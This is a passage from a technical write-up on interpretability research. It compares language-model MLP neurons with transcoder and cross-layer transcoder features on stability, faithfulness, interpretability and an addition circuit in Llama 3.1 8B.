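This is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.1 for 100. The feature may correctly identify the concept and write the right output but still score badly because it merges 100 separate responses into one. Olah makes a similar point that an explanation need not reproduce every small effect of superposition.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether the same features appear when training starts from a different random seed. They counted a feature as stable if a second run learned one with closely matching reading and writing directions. In a transcoder with a million features for the same layer, only about 22,000 were stable. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units when they count each neuron's positive and negative signs separately.

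Those two numbers are similar partly by coincidence, because only 10,500 of the stable features were neuron features. In the smallest transcoder, which had about 32,000 features, neuron features were a much larger share of the stable ones, at 7,600 out of 9,800. Making the dictionary 32 times wider therefore added few stable features, and most of the added ones were not copies of neurons.

The result also depends on the activation function, which was TopK in these transcoders. With JumpReLU, which Anthropic uses for its CLTs, a transcoder with about 262,000 features had 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. Transcoders can therefore reliably learn features other than neurons, though Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what those features represent.

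In the TopK transcoders, neuron features and other features also differed in how far training moved them from their random starting directions. Neuron features lost almost all resemblance to those directions, while the other features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48, so the final directions of many of them may be partly due to chance. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were still active had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

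### Cross-layer features resemble neurons less

Shabalin and Piotrowski made a smaller study of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they computed the share of its decoder that goes to later layers,

(sum of ‖dₖ‖² over later layers) / (sum of ‖dₖ‖² over all layers it writes to),

where dₖ is the vector it writes to layer k. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer and one of length 2 to the next has a share of 4/5.

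The larger this share, the less the feature's encoder resembled any neuron's. The correlation was between −0.59 and −0.93 in every layer they examined. They think this and the Jacobian results suggest that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the original model, but they call the finding preliminary.

A more favourable explanation is that the CLT correctly captures cross-layer superposition. Features that do this should not look like any single neuron, so even a perfect CLT could show the same negative correlation. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how the CLT and the model respond to changes, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not do for CLTs. The finding fits the unfaithfulness that Lange and colleagues demonstrated in their XOR network, but it is weak evidence of the same fault in language models.

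### What neurons miss

Neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope transcoders when both had between 10 and 100 active units per token, but not lower than TopK transcoders. A graph that included every neuron would have a perfect score of 1, so the weakness of neurons here is that it takes more of them to cover the same computation.

Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features at ordinary activation strengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a further excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the excerpts came from the whole range. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may therefore be wrong on a prompt that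 activates it moderately.

Standard benchmarks can hide this problem. On 113 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or programming code, the best single neuron generally matched or beat the best transcoder feature. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that neurons can match trained features on standard benchmarks.

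The clearest advantage for transcoders came from a test on 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature or neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons. The neurons still carried some of the information, since they could help a classifier detect the pairs, but no neuron was specific to one pair.

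How a transcoder is trained also makes a large difference here. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder succeeded on only 2.6% of the pairs, while one whose training also required the first part of its dictionary to work alone succeeded on 21.7%.

A transcoder can provide features that are more specific than individual neurons. When Gemma 3 4B was prompted to translate the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons in layer 22, none of them specific to red. One responded to "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had features that responded only to "red", and their directions were close to combinations of a few neurons. A person reading the neuron circuit would have to work out that combination from three misleading labels.

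Changes in how models are built may make neurons more useful. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have far more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, one such model, neurons succeeded on 20.1% of the word pairs. *Sparse Transformer* goes further by limiting how many neurons can be active. In its small model, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce most of the probability of a prediction. With 8 active neurons per layer instead of 64, a model needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to predict text equally well, at least at this scale.

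### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Udell's main example of a successful CLT circuit was addition, which researchers have also traced to individual neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" At layer 18, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for a written sum, and later layers convert 14 to February.

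To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the internal vector from a question about months into an unrelated sum. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the total they expected, such as 14, or that total plus 100. It never answered with a month. This is strong evidence that both tasks use the same internal representation of the sum.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. The neurons form groups, and each group computes where the sum falls on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found circles of this kind in number representations. The neurons therefore carry out a step of the "Clock" algorithm that the earlier study could not fully isolate.

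Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in public transcoders for this layer. In the largest transcoder, 87 features wrote strongly to the part of the vector that holds the sum. Removing these features' contributions to the MLP's output lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Switching off the 28 neurons themselves similarly lowered it to 23.6%.

Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched the output direction of one of the 28 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artefacts of training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, so the other 24 evidently matter once the 63 are removed. This resembles the earlier OR example, where either input was enough.

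A CLT is therefore not necessary for addition, and the neurons give a more compact account than a lookup table. But Feucht and colleagues knew to look for the sum, so they trained a small subspace to carry it and then searched for neurons that write to that subspace. Researchers who don't know which intermediate quantities a model computes cannot start this way, but they can use an attribution graph to find candidates.
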